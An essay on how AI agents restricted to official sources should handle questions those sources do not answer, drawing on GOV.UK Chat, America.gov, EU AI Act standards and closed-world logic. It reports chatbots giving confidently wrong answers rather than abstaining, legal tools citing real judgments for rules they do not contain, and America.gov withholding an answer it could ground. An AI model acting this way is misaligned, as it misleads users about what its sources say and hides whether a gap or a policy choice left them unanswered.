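# What an AI agent should do when its authoritative sources are silent

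## Why restrict an agent to official sources, and what does the restriction cost?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user, often with tools such as a search engine. A language model is a system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Some organisations allow their agents to answer only from sources approved in advance, such as government guidance, published standards or clinical guidelines. The list of approved sources is the agent's whitelist, and all the documents it permits form the agent's authoritative corpus.

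Any corpus will leave some questions wholly or partly unanswered. Whatever it leaves unanswered is a gap, and the corpus is silent on it. The agent can then abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks adequate grounds. It can flag the gap by stating that the sources do not cover the point. It can also turn to sources outside the whitelist, or reason by analogy from cases that the approved documents cover. The choice matters to the person asking, who may be deciding whether to claim a benefit, file a tax return or take a medicine.

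### How a restricted agent works

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds passages relevant to the question and a language model writes its answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers from the British government's website, is a well-documented example. The Government Digital Service, which builds the chatbot, describes the steps in its engineering account, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

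In advance, the team splits each web page into sections by heading, and a second model converts each section into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user sends a message, the language model first classifies it as a greeting, a request for advice or a question about guidance, because each needs a different response. For a question about guidance, the system searches for the sections closest to it in meaning, then ranks more current and more relevant types of document higher. The language model receives the best matches with an instruction to base its answer only on them, and it writes a reply that cites the pages it used. A final filter screens the draft before the user sees it.

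The model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up. A large model can explain capital gains tax without any documents, for example. GOV.UK is probably an important part of such models' training data, as Majithia, Shinde and colleagues note in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026). So a restricted agent always has a second source that is not on the whitelist, and this source is hard to inspect and may be out of date.

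Corpus coverage is the share of relevant questions that the corpus can answer. It can differ from the answer rate, the share of questions the agent answers. The answer rate falls below corpus coverage when the search misses a relevant page. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some questions in GOV.UK Chat's first trial went unanswered only because the relevant page was too long to pass to the model. The answer rate can also exceed corpus coverage if the model fills gaps from parametric knowledge, which is more worrying because the user sees nothing wrong.

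Operators can restrict an agent by filtering web domains, curating a store of documents, or instructing the model to answer only from the text it receives. They often combine these methods.

With a domain filter, the agent searches the live web but sees results only from listed sites, such as those ending in .gov. This keeps forum posts and scam pages away from the model. But it also lets through anything the approved sites host, which may include superseded guidance, press releases and old consultation papers. Official pages vary a good deal in how well they support an answer, so the GOV.UK Chat team reviewed every type of document on the site and gave each a weight in the search.

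A curated store gives the operator tighter control over what goes in, but it may leave out useful pages. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the tool's entry in the government's public record of algorithms, reports that GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages and the chatbot's store has about 100,000. The filter mainly removes whole documents that are likely to contain personal data. If one of the removed pages held the answer to a question, the chatbot would find nothing, just as it would if the government had never published on the subject. The practical loss may be small. The Government Digital Service elsewhere counts only about 80,000 pages of guidance on the site, so most of the missing pages are probably not guidance.

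A domain filter and a curated store control what the model reads, but not what it writes. Only an instruction tells the model not to answer from its training, and the model can fail to follow it. According to GOV.UK Chat's official record, the system "requests" the model to ignore its training data. When a reader asked in 2024 how the team kept the model to GOV.UK content, the lead data scientist replied that careful prompting made the system rely "mainly on the context and not knowledge in its weights". "Mainly" leaves room for answers from training, and with an instruction alone, these can look identical to answers from the documents.

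### What the whitelist buys

An open-web search can return pages that are false, outdated or malicious. Majithia and colleagues give this as one reason for checking answers against GOV.UK text rather than the whole internet. A whitelist removes most such pages before the model reads anything.

The restriction also makes each claim traceable to someone responsible for it. When a reply links to a page of guidance, the user can check the claim there, and the responsible department can correct the page if it is wrong. An answer from the model's parametric knowledge has no source page to check and no department responsible for correcting it. GOV.UK Chat's search index adds pages as departments publish or update them, so a correction can reach the chatbot without retraining the model.

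All this assumes that the listed sources deserve their place, and people call a source "authoritative" for two different reasons. Some sources have the power to settle a question, as a licensing body does when it sets its own application fee. Others have a good record of being right, as a clinical guideline or a statistics office might. They report facts they don't decide, such as whether a drug works or how much prices have risen, so they can be mistaken in a way that the licensing body cannot be about its own fee.

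Much government guidance restates legislation in plain English, and where the two differ a tribunal applies the legislation. Majithia and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that a citizen's question has only one source of authoritative truth, the text on the government's website. A guidance page gets its authority from the law and from its record, usually a good one, of summarising the law faithfully. Whether a source settles a matter or only reports it affects what a gap means. If the only body that could make a rule has published none, there may be no rule, but if a statistics office has published no figure, the thing it would have measured still exists.

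### The same questions without a whitelist

Majithia and colleagues, working with the Open Data Institute, a London research body, tested how well language models could answer questions about GOV.UK content from what they had learned in training, without documents or search. They had a language model generate 22,066 pairs of questions and answers from 2,781 pages of the site, with phrasing modelled on real posts from online forums. They then put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four more from OpenAI.

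To score a reply, the researchers broke the expected answer into $K$ separate facts and the model's reply into $\hat{K}$ separate claims. A small judge model then counted the claims, $S$, that the expected facts supported. The score combines precision (how much of the reply has support) with recall (how much of the expected answer it recovers):

$$P = \frac{S}{\hat{K}}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

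If a reply makes 20 claims, 10 of them supported, and the expected answer has 10 facts, the reply has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.67.

Average scores ranged from 0.745 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.873 for Claude-4.5-Haiku. Every model's median was higher than its mean, which suggests a tail of poor answers among mostly good ones. The Open Data Institute published examples of poor answers whose wording would not alert a user to the mistake. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where the grant does not exist.

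There is some reason to doubt the scores. Claude-4.5-Haiku made on average 16.6 more claims than the expected answer contained, yet its score of 0.87 implies that at least three-quarters of its claims were supported. If a typical expected answer contained ten facts, those ten facts would have to support about 20 claims. Either the replies were very repetitive or the judge, itself a small model, was too lenient. The ranking is probably more informative than the scores. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

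The finding most relevant to gaps is that, without worked examples in the prompt, the models declined to answer between 0% and 1.37% of the time. The abstention detector wrongly flagged about 0.67% of ordinary answers, so most of those rates are indistinguishable from zero. The Open Data Institute concludes that AI "is not brave enough" to admit ignorance, and that giving no advice is better than giving bad advice.

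That is fair, since models that were sometimes badly wrong should sometimes have declined. But the researchers generated every question from a GOV.UK page, so every question had an official answer. The benchmark therefore tests only for gaps in what the models had learned, and it cannot show how a model behaves when the government has published nothing on a question.

For the more recent *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. The recurring faults were presenting old rules or figures as current and giving one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. A well-kept official corpus helps prevent both faults because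 its publishers update the pages and mark where each rule applies.

### GOV.UK Chat in use

The chatbot began in 2023 as an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The team invited 1,000 users to a trial, and nearly 70% of the 157 who answered a survey found the responses useful, but the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. The team saw a few hallucinations (incorrect information presented as fact), mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. It also noticed that some users dismissed the risk of error because the answers carried the GOV.UK name. Restricting a chatbot to an official source therefore has a drawback, because the source's credibility carries over to answers that only paraphrase it.

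Two public pilots followed. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 users asked a web version 23,838 questions, and 641 people later asked 2,670 questions over four weeks through the GOV.UK app. The accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and better underlying models, but does not say how much each contributed.

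Subject experts and automated tools rated the service's answers accurate only if they met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the 10% that failed answered only part of the question, so that figure is not a rate of false statements. An incomplete answer can still do harm if it omits a condition that makes the reader ineligible.

The agent now answers 88% of in-scope questions. The service doesn't specify whether its accuracy score is a simple share of answers, or whether the score and the answer rate describe the same questions. If both are true, then of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get a fully accurate answer, 9 get an answer that falls short in some way, and 12 get no answer. The selective risk, meaning the share of answers that are wrong, would be 10% if any shortfall counts as wrong. Whether that level of risk justifies leaving 12 questions unanswered depends on how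 much worse a wrong answer is than none, which is the core of any rule for abstaining.

The 12 are not all gaps in government guidance. During the web pilot, the team found people phrasing questions in ways the chatbot could not answer with confidence, even where guidance may well have existed. The remedy was to let the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous. This is sensible and takes little effort, and an agent should probably do it before saying that its sources have no answer, since a search for the wrong thing will also find nothing.

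When GOV.UK holds only part of an answer, the chatbot gives a "partial" answer and points to the most relevant guidance. The team says that when guidance is thin or the question is out of scope, a partial response that acknowledges the limitation, or no response, is better than a misleading one.

Some people wanted an adviser with access to their personal records, and people can't learn from published guidance why their own payment is late. The service is working on a longer-term plan to hand them over to departmental support staff within the same interface.

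The pilot findings do not cover where people went after the chatbot gave them no answer. If they asked an unrestricted assistant instead, the restriction protected the service's accuracy figure more than it protected them. This seems to be the weakest point in the case for giving no answer rather than a hedged one, and the design's handover to staff would address it.

The official launch in May 2026 followed a soft launch in the app on 26 March. Between the two, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the recent pilot but gives no new breakdown.

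The chatbot's 90% is not comparable with the scores from the Open Data Institute's test. Assessors produced the 90% by judging real answers against publishing standards, whereas the Institute's test used a judge model to match claims to synthetic answers. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no figures for those assistants.

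### Errors inside the whitelist

A restricted agent can still be wrong about what its own sources contain. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three commercial research tools that draw on legal databases (Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research) and GPT-4, a general model. They gave the systems over 200 legal queries and checked the output by hand. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

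They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supports a proposition. Whitelists do little to stop the second kind of error, in which the tool cites a real judgment from an approved database for a rule that the judgment does not contain. Because every document involved is genuine, neither a domain filter nor a curated store catches the error, and the citation makes it more persuasive.

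The 42% figure comes from 2024 products and is not a reliable guide to today's error rates. By February 2025, the law firm Linklaters had found significant improvements. In its *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark*, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 answered 50 hard questions of English law more accurately than earlier models, with fewer fictitious or incorrect citations. Those were general models, so the result does not necessarily mean that restricted legal tools have improved, but GOV.UK Chat's rise to 90% is evidence of the same trend in a restricted system. Somebody still has to check whether the cited passage supports the claim, because the whitelist does not check this.

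### America.gov and questions the operator excludes

The United States government launched its own service, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It runs on two commercial models, Grok and Gemini, and the government promises on the site that every answer comes from official government websites, with links to the originals. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the site is described there as turning 29,000 websites into one. That corpus is far broader and less uniform than GOV.UK guidance.

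Scribner quotes statements from the site's explanatory pages about where answers come from and which subjects are off limits, such as campaign and party information. The quoted statements include no rule for questions that no official page answers.

The novelist and newsletter writer Bruce (2026), in *We now have a website to navigate questions about our government*, asked the chatbot whether Mexico had paid for the border wall. In the shortened reply that Bruce printed, the chatbot said that no official US record shows such a payment and that it had found no official source stating that Mexico transferred the money. This is only one anecdote, but the reply handles silence reasonably because it describes the records and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

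The chatbot gave a different kind of non-answer within a day of its launch. On 29 September it told users that official federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election. On 30 September it answered the same question by saying that it does not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". That same day it still cited official price data to contradict President Trump's claim of record inflation under Joe Biden. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings.

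Whatever the cause, the chatbot refused rather than abstained. An agent refuses when it withholds an answer for reasons of safety or policy, and abstains when it lacks the grounds to give one. Here the grounds existed, and the chatbot had used them the day before. Restricting an agent to official sources lets the operator control both the documents and the list of permitted subjects. When the operator is also a party to the dispute, users have good reason to want to know which of the two left them without an answer. The second day's reply at least cited a policy. If it had been "no official information found", a user would have mistaken a decision about the chatbot for a gap in the federal record.

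## What does it mean for an official source to be silent?

When a restricted agent finds nothing, it may tell the user that its sources do not cover the question. That statement can describe at least eight situations. The search may have missed a page that holds the answer. The answer may be in a document that costs money, exists only as a draft or is due next year. The agent may have an old document whose answer is no longer right. The subject may lie outside the authority's remit. The authority may have studied the question and found too little evidence, or left the decision to the reader. The user should search again, pay, wait, ask another body or decide alone, depending on the situation.

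### Answers the agent fails to reach

An agent can miss an answer because the page is too long for the model, as in GOV.UK Chat's first trial, or because the page and the question use different words. Suppose a company asks when the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, will apply to its software for sorting CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists such software as high-risk, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, sets the date from which high-risk duties apply. But the recital that explains the date refers to systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(2) and Annex III" and mentions neither CVs nor recruitment, so a search based on similarity of meaning could easily miss it. The agent should identify the software's legal category and search for that. It should not tell the user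 that the sources are silent, because they contain the answer.

An out-of-date document is harder to notice because the agent does find an answer. The AI Act as published in 2024 gives 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. An agent with only that text would tell the company that its duties had already begun, but the 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. Stored copies of web pages also go out of date. A May 2026 copy of the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists the first standard as expected that year, but that standard was published in July.

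Official pages can also contradict each other. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Parliament and the Council adopted the amending regulation, but the regulation is dated 8 July. An agent should follow the regulation, because it is the authoritative source for its own date.

Other answers are behind paywalls. Many EU product laws rely on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. National standards bodies sell these standards, so a restricted agent will often have a standard's title and summary but not its text.

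The EU Court of Justice ruled on access to these documents in March 2024, in case C-588/21 P. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that this creates an overriding public interest in disclosure.

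The judgment concerned documents that the Commission holds, and the Court left open whether copyright protects them. It did not make standards free to download. In late 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose material many European standards incorporate, went to the General Court to challenge the Commission's release of such texts. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of technical standards under the AI Act, treats the ruling and the cost of standards together as one of the challenges facing the Act's standards.

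The ruling probably does not extend to drafts either, since the Court relied on legal effects that drafts lack. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft AI Act standard at prices from 173.40 euros. When an agent meets a paywall, it should give the document's title, number and seller, and say that it has not read the text. If the document is a harmonised standard in force, the agent should add that the user can ask the Commission for access.

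### Questions the authority has not answered

Some questions go to the wrong authority. The 2026 regulation takes AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and leaves it to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must amend to include equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028. A maker of industrial robots who asks an agent with only AI Act guidance about its duties will therefore learn little, however well the agent searches. The useful reply names the other law. (The regulation also lets machinery makers rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, so here the legislature itself has authorised borrowing from another field.)

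At other times the right authority has promised a document but not yet published it. Providers of high-risk systems will need a plan for monitoring them after sale. The regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance on that plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. An agent can report the document's title, publisher and deadline, which is far more useful than "no guidance found". It should present the date as a deadline, not a prediction, because the Commission and the standards bodies have missed several deadlines under this Act.

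One of those was for guidelines on how to tell whether an AI system is high-risk. The Commission was due to publish them by 2 February 2026 but released a draft on 19 May, with comments open until 23 June. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that it was unclear when the Commission would finalise them, and they still appear to be a draft. A company deciding how to classify its product would want to know what the draft contains and that the Commission may change it.

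Operators could keep drafts off the whitelist to avoid confusion, but the agent would then imply that the Commission had produced nothing. It seems better to include drafts with a label that the agent must repeat whenever it uses a draft.

### Findings that look like gaps

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts, advises American clinicians on screening and other preventive care for people without symptoms. It grades the services it reviews. An A or a B is a recommendation to offer the service, a C means offering it selectively, and a D is a recommendation against it. When the Task Force concludes that the evidence is insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms, it issues an "I statement".

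In 2023 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force issued an I statement, a finding of insufficient evidence, on visual skin examination, in which a clinician checks the skin of someone without symptoms for signs of cancer. Suppose a user asks an agent whether to have this done every year, and the agent has been instructed to say so when its documents do not contain the answer. The I statement is an answer, because the Task Force examined the studies and reached a conclusion about them. It would therefore be false for the agent to reply "my sources do not say," even though a passage about insufficient evidence can easily be mistaken for a missing answer.

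The answer is also useful to the user, who learns that the Task Force neither recommends the examination nor advises against it. The Task Force says that patients who are offered a service with an I statement should understand the uncertainty. The statement covers only people without symptoms, so it gives no reason to ignore a changing mole.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of reporting an I statement as advice against the service. A D grade requires at least moderate certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, and an I statement means the Task Force lacks that certainty.

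If the Task Force had never reviewed skin examinations, good studies might still exist, and a wider search could settle the question. After an I statement, a wider search is less promising because the Task Force has already looked and did not find enough evidence. The main exception is studies published since the review, so the agent should give the year of the statement.

Authorities also leave some matters to the reader on purpose. The draft AI Act standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it specifies no acceptable levels. If a provider asks an agent what error rate the draft permits, the agent should tell the provider to expect no figure there, because providers have to set and justify the limit themselves. An agent that reports only that it found no figure may leave the provider looking for one, and if it supplies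 a plausible figure from its training, it has invented a rule. The Task Force's C grade similarly leaves the decision to the clinician's judgement and the patient's preferences.

### The AI Act's missing standards

The risk management draft is one of a set of late documents that show how several kinds of silence can apply to one question. The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 9, for example, requires providers to identify, evaluate and reduce foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, but gives no detailed method. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail.

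Providers do not have to use the standards, but they have a strong reason to. If a system complies with a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. According to the Commission's FAQ, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to show that the system does not conform. The presumption extends only to requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission restates in its amended request for the standards. An annex to each cited standard matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act.

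In May 2023, the Commission sent its original request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work on AI through a joint committee. They missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 with a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the final vote if its public consultation went well, and that they would then deal with the comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time, but the first version of a standard may go out with known criticisms unanswered.

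By January 2026, several standards were expected in April 2027, according to *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* by CADE, a civil society project. CADE distinguishes two possible substitutes: the non-binding interim guidelines that the Commission was planning, and "common specifications", which are binding technical requirements that the Act lets the Commission adopt. An agent that finds a standard missing should therefore look for both substitutes.

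The legislature eventually postponed the duties through the 2026 regulation, which lists the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The first standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records by which a provider keeps its systems in line with the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, records that the Commission then reviewed the standard and cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. Between publication and citation, a company could follow the standard but gained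 no presumption of conformity from doing so. An agent that said in August that the Act had a harmonised standard would have been correct, but could have misled a company that wanted legal protection.

The other standards were still unfinished on 21 October, according to the Parliament's briefing. In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as open for consultation. Those on bias and data quality had not yet reached that stage.

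The draft risk management standard is numbered prEN 18228. Its entry in a standards shop, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, shows that it entered consultation on 7 May 2026, about 15 months late. The German consultation did not close until 11 November. Some of the draft's requirements also depend on the unfinished logging standard, so even a reader who bought the draft would find part of the content missing.

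The draft's cover carries a warning that it "shall not be referred to as a European Standard", but an agent could easily do so anyway. The shop's entry lists a forecast date, 30 March 2027, as the "Publication Date", and its summary calls the draft "this standard". DIN's catalogue heads its entry "DIN EN 18228", without the "pr" that marks a draft, although a label and the full title below it both show the document's status. If the search passes on only the heading, the model could mistake the draft for a finished standard.

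Outsiders also know little about how these texts are developed. In 2025, a civil society organisation complained that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found no maladministration by the Commission in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She did encourage the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to be more open, and publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

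These are suggestions, so the practice may not change. If the bodies did publish their minutes, readers could sometimes find out whether the drafters left a topic out of a standard deliberately or never discussed it, which is often unclear from the finished text.

### What the agent should reply

Suppose a provider asks a restricted agent which harmonised standard covers risk management under the AI Act. The whitelist admits EU institutions and standards bodies' catalogues. A good reply would be:

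> I found no harmonised standard in force for the AI Act's risk management requirements (Article 9). CEN and CENELEC are drafting one, prEN 18228, "AI Risk Management", but it may change, and following the draft gives you no presumption of conformity. One catalogue lists a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027, after which the Commission would still have to review the standard and cite it in the Official Journal. The Commission has cited one AI Act standard so far, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management (Article 17). It touches on risk management, but I do not have its full text and cannot confirm that it covers any part of Article 9. The annex that matches its clauses to the Act would show whether it does. Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to most of those built into regulated products. Machinery has its own rules.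 Using a standard is voluntary, so you can prepare from the text of Article 9 now. The AI Act Service Desk answers questions about the Act. My latest official information on the standards dates from 21 October 2026, so the Official Journal may have newer citations.

The reply includes the second paragraph because an agent could easily name the wrong standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286 as also addressing "measures on risk management". A search for a published AI Act standard on risk management would probably return that sentence, and a model could then confidently name EN 18286 and cite a real official source. The provider might then buy EN 18286 and assume it had dealt with Article 9.

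The reply also separates the duty from the means of proving compliance. Article 9 already requires risk management, so the law is not silent on it. Only the standard is missing, and a provider told only "there is no standard yet" might conclude that it had nothing to do until 2027. The reply does not suggest an international risk management standard as a substitute, because that would be an argument by analogy and would need its own justification.

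### An order of checks

An agent can tell the kinds of silence apart by running checks in order before it reports a gap. It should begin with the documents it already has, because those checks take little effort and most often turn up an answer. The later checks need lists of what each authority is responsible for, catalogues of standards and official registers. The whitelist should include these sources, although an operator who builds a store only to answer users' questions could easily leave them out because they contain few answers themselves.

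1. Search again with the official terms, the legal category and any document numbers. If the question is ambiguous, ask the user what they mean. Check too whether the operator has removed relevant documents from the store.

2. Look for amendments and later editions of whatever the search returns. This has to come before the agent relies on any passage, including an I statement, which the Task Force may replace with a grade when new studies appear.

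3. Read the current passages for a finding of insufficient evidence or a decision left to the reader. Either one is the authority's position, and the agent should report it as an answer.

4. Compare the question with the authority's remit and the document's stated scope. If it falls outside them, name the body or law that does cover it, and search there if the whitelist allows. There is no point in waiting for a document from a body that would never write one.

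5. Look for the document in catalogues, work programmes and registers. It may be in force but behind a paywall, in draft, or due by a certain date. Take its legal status from the register that confers it, which for an AI Act standard is the Official Journal, and not from a press release or a shop.

6. If all this turns up nothing, report that the responsible authority appears to have published nothing on the question and has announced no plans to. Only at this point is it worth asking whether the absence of a record is itself evidence that no such rule or fact exists.

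## When is silence itself evidence?

If the responsible authority appears to have published nothing on a question, an agent can report the gap, or it can go further and answer "no". Sometimes "no" is right, as when a traveller finds no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse in an airline's timetable and concludes that the airline does not fly that route. But if a medicine's list of known side effects doesn't mention hair loss, a patient cannot conclude that the medicine never causes it.

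The difference is that the airline decides which flights exist and lists them all, while the manufacturer can list only the reactions that somebody has noticed. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of producing no cases. The list would then probably omit the harm even though it is real.

### Closed and open worlds

If a database neither contains nor implies a statement, a program can treat the statement as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, or as unknown, which they call the open-world assumption. The timetable example comes from Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977).

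A school has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). Its database lists four pairs: a teaches A, b teaches B, c teaches C, and a also teaches B. Who does not teach B? Most people would answer c and d. An open-world program can name nobody, because no entry states that anyone does not teach B. It would need the eight missing pairs as explicit negative facts, and in a real database such facts usually far outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption supplies them automatically:

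$$\overline{D} = \{\neg P(t) : D \nvdash P(t)\}$$

Here $D$ is the database, $P(t)$ is any basic statement such as "c teaches B", and $\nvdash$ means "does not prove". The program adds all these negations to $D$ and reasons from the combined set.

Reiter points out that the method "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If the school had not recorded whether teacher a teaches C, the program would answer that a does not.

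The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions when a source gives alternatives. Suppose a page states that either the council or a national agency issues a certain permit, and no page states which. A closed-world program cannot prove that the council issues it, so it concludes that the council does not. It concludes the same about the agency, which contradicts the page. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database containing only Horn clauses, a type of statement that cannot express "either A or B". Official guidance often contains such alternatives, so an agent cannot safely apply the assumption to everything it reads.

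### Negation as failure

In *Negation as Failure*, Clark (1978) studied a closely related rule that lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. He showed that the rule yields only conclusions that follow from a "completed" version of the database, roughly one in which "if" statements are read as "if and only if".

Suppose a museum's web page lists free entry for students and people over 65. This does not rule out free entry for anyone else. If an agent treats the list as complete, it will conclude that a 40-year-old who is not a student has to pay. That conclusion is sound only if the page lists every ground for free entry, and pages that begin "you may qualify if" often don't.

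The completed database also needs rules about names, and by default the program treats two different names as two different things. This matters when an agent searches British guidance for "acetaminophen" and finds nothing, because the drug's British name is paracetamol.

A restricted agent that uses RAG rarely meets Clark's standard. A database program can try every possible proof, but the agent reads only the few passages that its search ranks highest, so a failed search leaves most of the corpus unread. If the agent then asserts that something named in the question does not exist, it does so without support, an error called premise denial.

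### Completeness statements

An organisation may have complete records on one subject and patchy records on another. Database researchers therefore let the keeper of a database declare which parts are complete. A completeness statement can cover a whole table or part of one, such as all scheduled departures from Vancouver this winter. A program querying the database then treats anything missing from the declared part as false (the closed-world assumption) and anything missing elsewhere as unknown (the open-world assumption).

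Some questions depend on both complete and incomplete records. Suppose an airline's list of flights is complete but its record of meals is not, and a passenger asks whether any flight to Paris serves a meal. If the list has no flights to Paris, the program can answer "no". If it has three flights to Paris but no meal is recorded for any of them, the answer is unknown.

The ordinary prose of an official document sometimes shows whether a list is complete. "The following are the only exemptions" means that it is, while "examples include" means there may be others. Some registers need no such statement because the entry itself creates the legal status. If an AI Act standard is missing from an up-to-date Official Journal, for example, it does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

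Operators can also write completeness statements for their own corpus, for example "all fees charged by this regulator, as of 1 December". The statement needs a date because the regulator may introduce a new fee the next day.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most official pages have no completeness statement, so the agent needs some other reason to trust their silence. People often reason from silence. In an example from Bayruns García's *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Victoria overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the claim because she would have heard about it from the newspapers if it were true.

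The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of belief in his 2010 book *Relying on Others* and in a 2011 chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In a review of *Relying on Others*, Machuca (2012) explains that the inference has two premises: if the claim were true, the person would have heard about it by now, and she has no memory of hearing it.

Goldberg gives five conditions that make such a belief reliable enough to count as knowledge, if it is also true and not true by luck:

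- A source exists that tends to report on such matters.
- The source reliably discovers and publishes the relevant facts.
- It has had enough time to do so.
- The person has come across no report.
- She would have come across a report if the source had published one.

For a restricted agent, the last condition depends on the search, and timing depends on both the publisher and the index. If a regulator adopts a rule on Monday and publishes it on Wednesday, and the agent's index updates on Thursday, the agent has no grounds for answering "no" on Tuesday.

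Goldberg distinguishes knowledge from justified belief. If the newspapers had been unable to report on wars during the hour when Victoria overheard her colleague, her belief that she would have heard about a war would have been false. She would still have been justified in dismissing her colleague's claim, because her sources are normally reliable and she is sensitive to that, but she would not have known that the claim was false. An operator can guard against such gaps by logging index failures and stopping the agent from answering "no" until the index works again.

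Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, extend Goldberg's account beyond human informants. They require only that a source track whether something is true and make the evidence available, which suits a register or a search index as well as a newspaper. They then propose a principle for sources with good coverage. For a high proportion of statements $p$, a person who relies on the source has evidence for $p$ if and only if $p$ is true. Writing $E(p)$ for "has evidence that $p$", the argument runs:

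$$\neg E(p) \;\rightarrow\; \neg p \;\rightarrow\; E(\neg p)$$

If the person lacks evidence for $p$, then $p$ is false. The principle also applies to "not $p$", so if $p$ is false, the person has evidence that it is false. The absence of evidence good enough to justify believing $p$ is therefore evidence good enough to justify rejecting it.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the principle. The principle implies that the source supplies evidence one way or the other on nearly every question in its field, which is close to a closed world. Pedersen and Kallestrup accept that some fields, possibly including arithmetic, could never meet it. A "high proportion" is also a poor guide to any single question, since a source that covers 95% of a field may have all its omissions in one part of it.

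### The closed-circle objection

People can feel sure that they would have heard about something when they wouldn't have. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen imagines someone whose whole social network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person would hear all about opera and ballet, but might not hear that the country was sliding into fascism. Nguyen calls a network an epistemic bubble when its coverage is inadequate because it leaves out relevant voices. Someone inside the bubble would find "I would have heard" just as convincing as Victoria does.

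A whitelist carries the same risk. The operator picks each source because it is reliable, but together the sources may still not cover the question.

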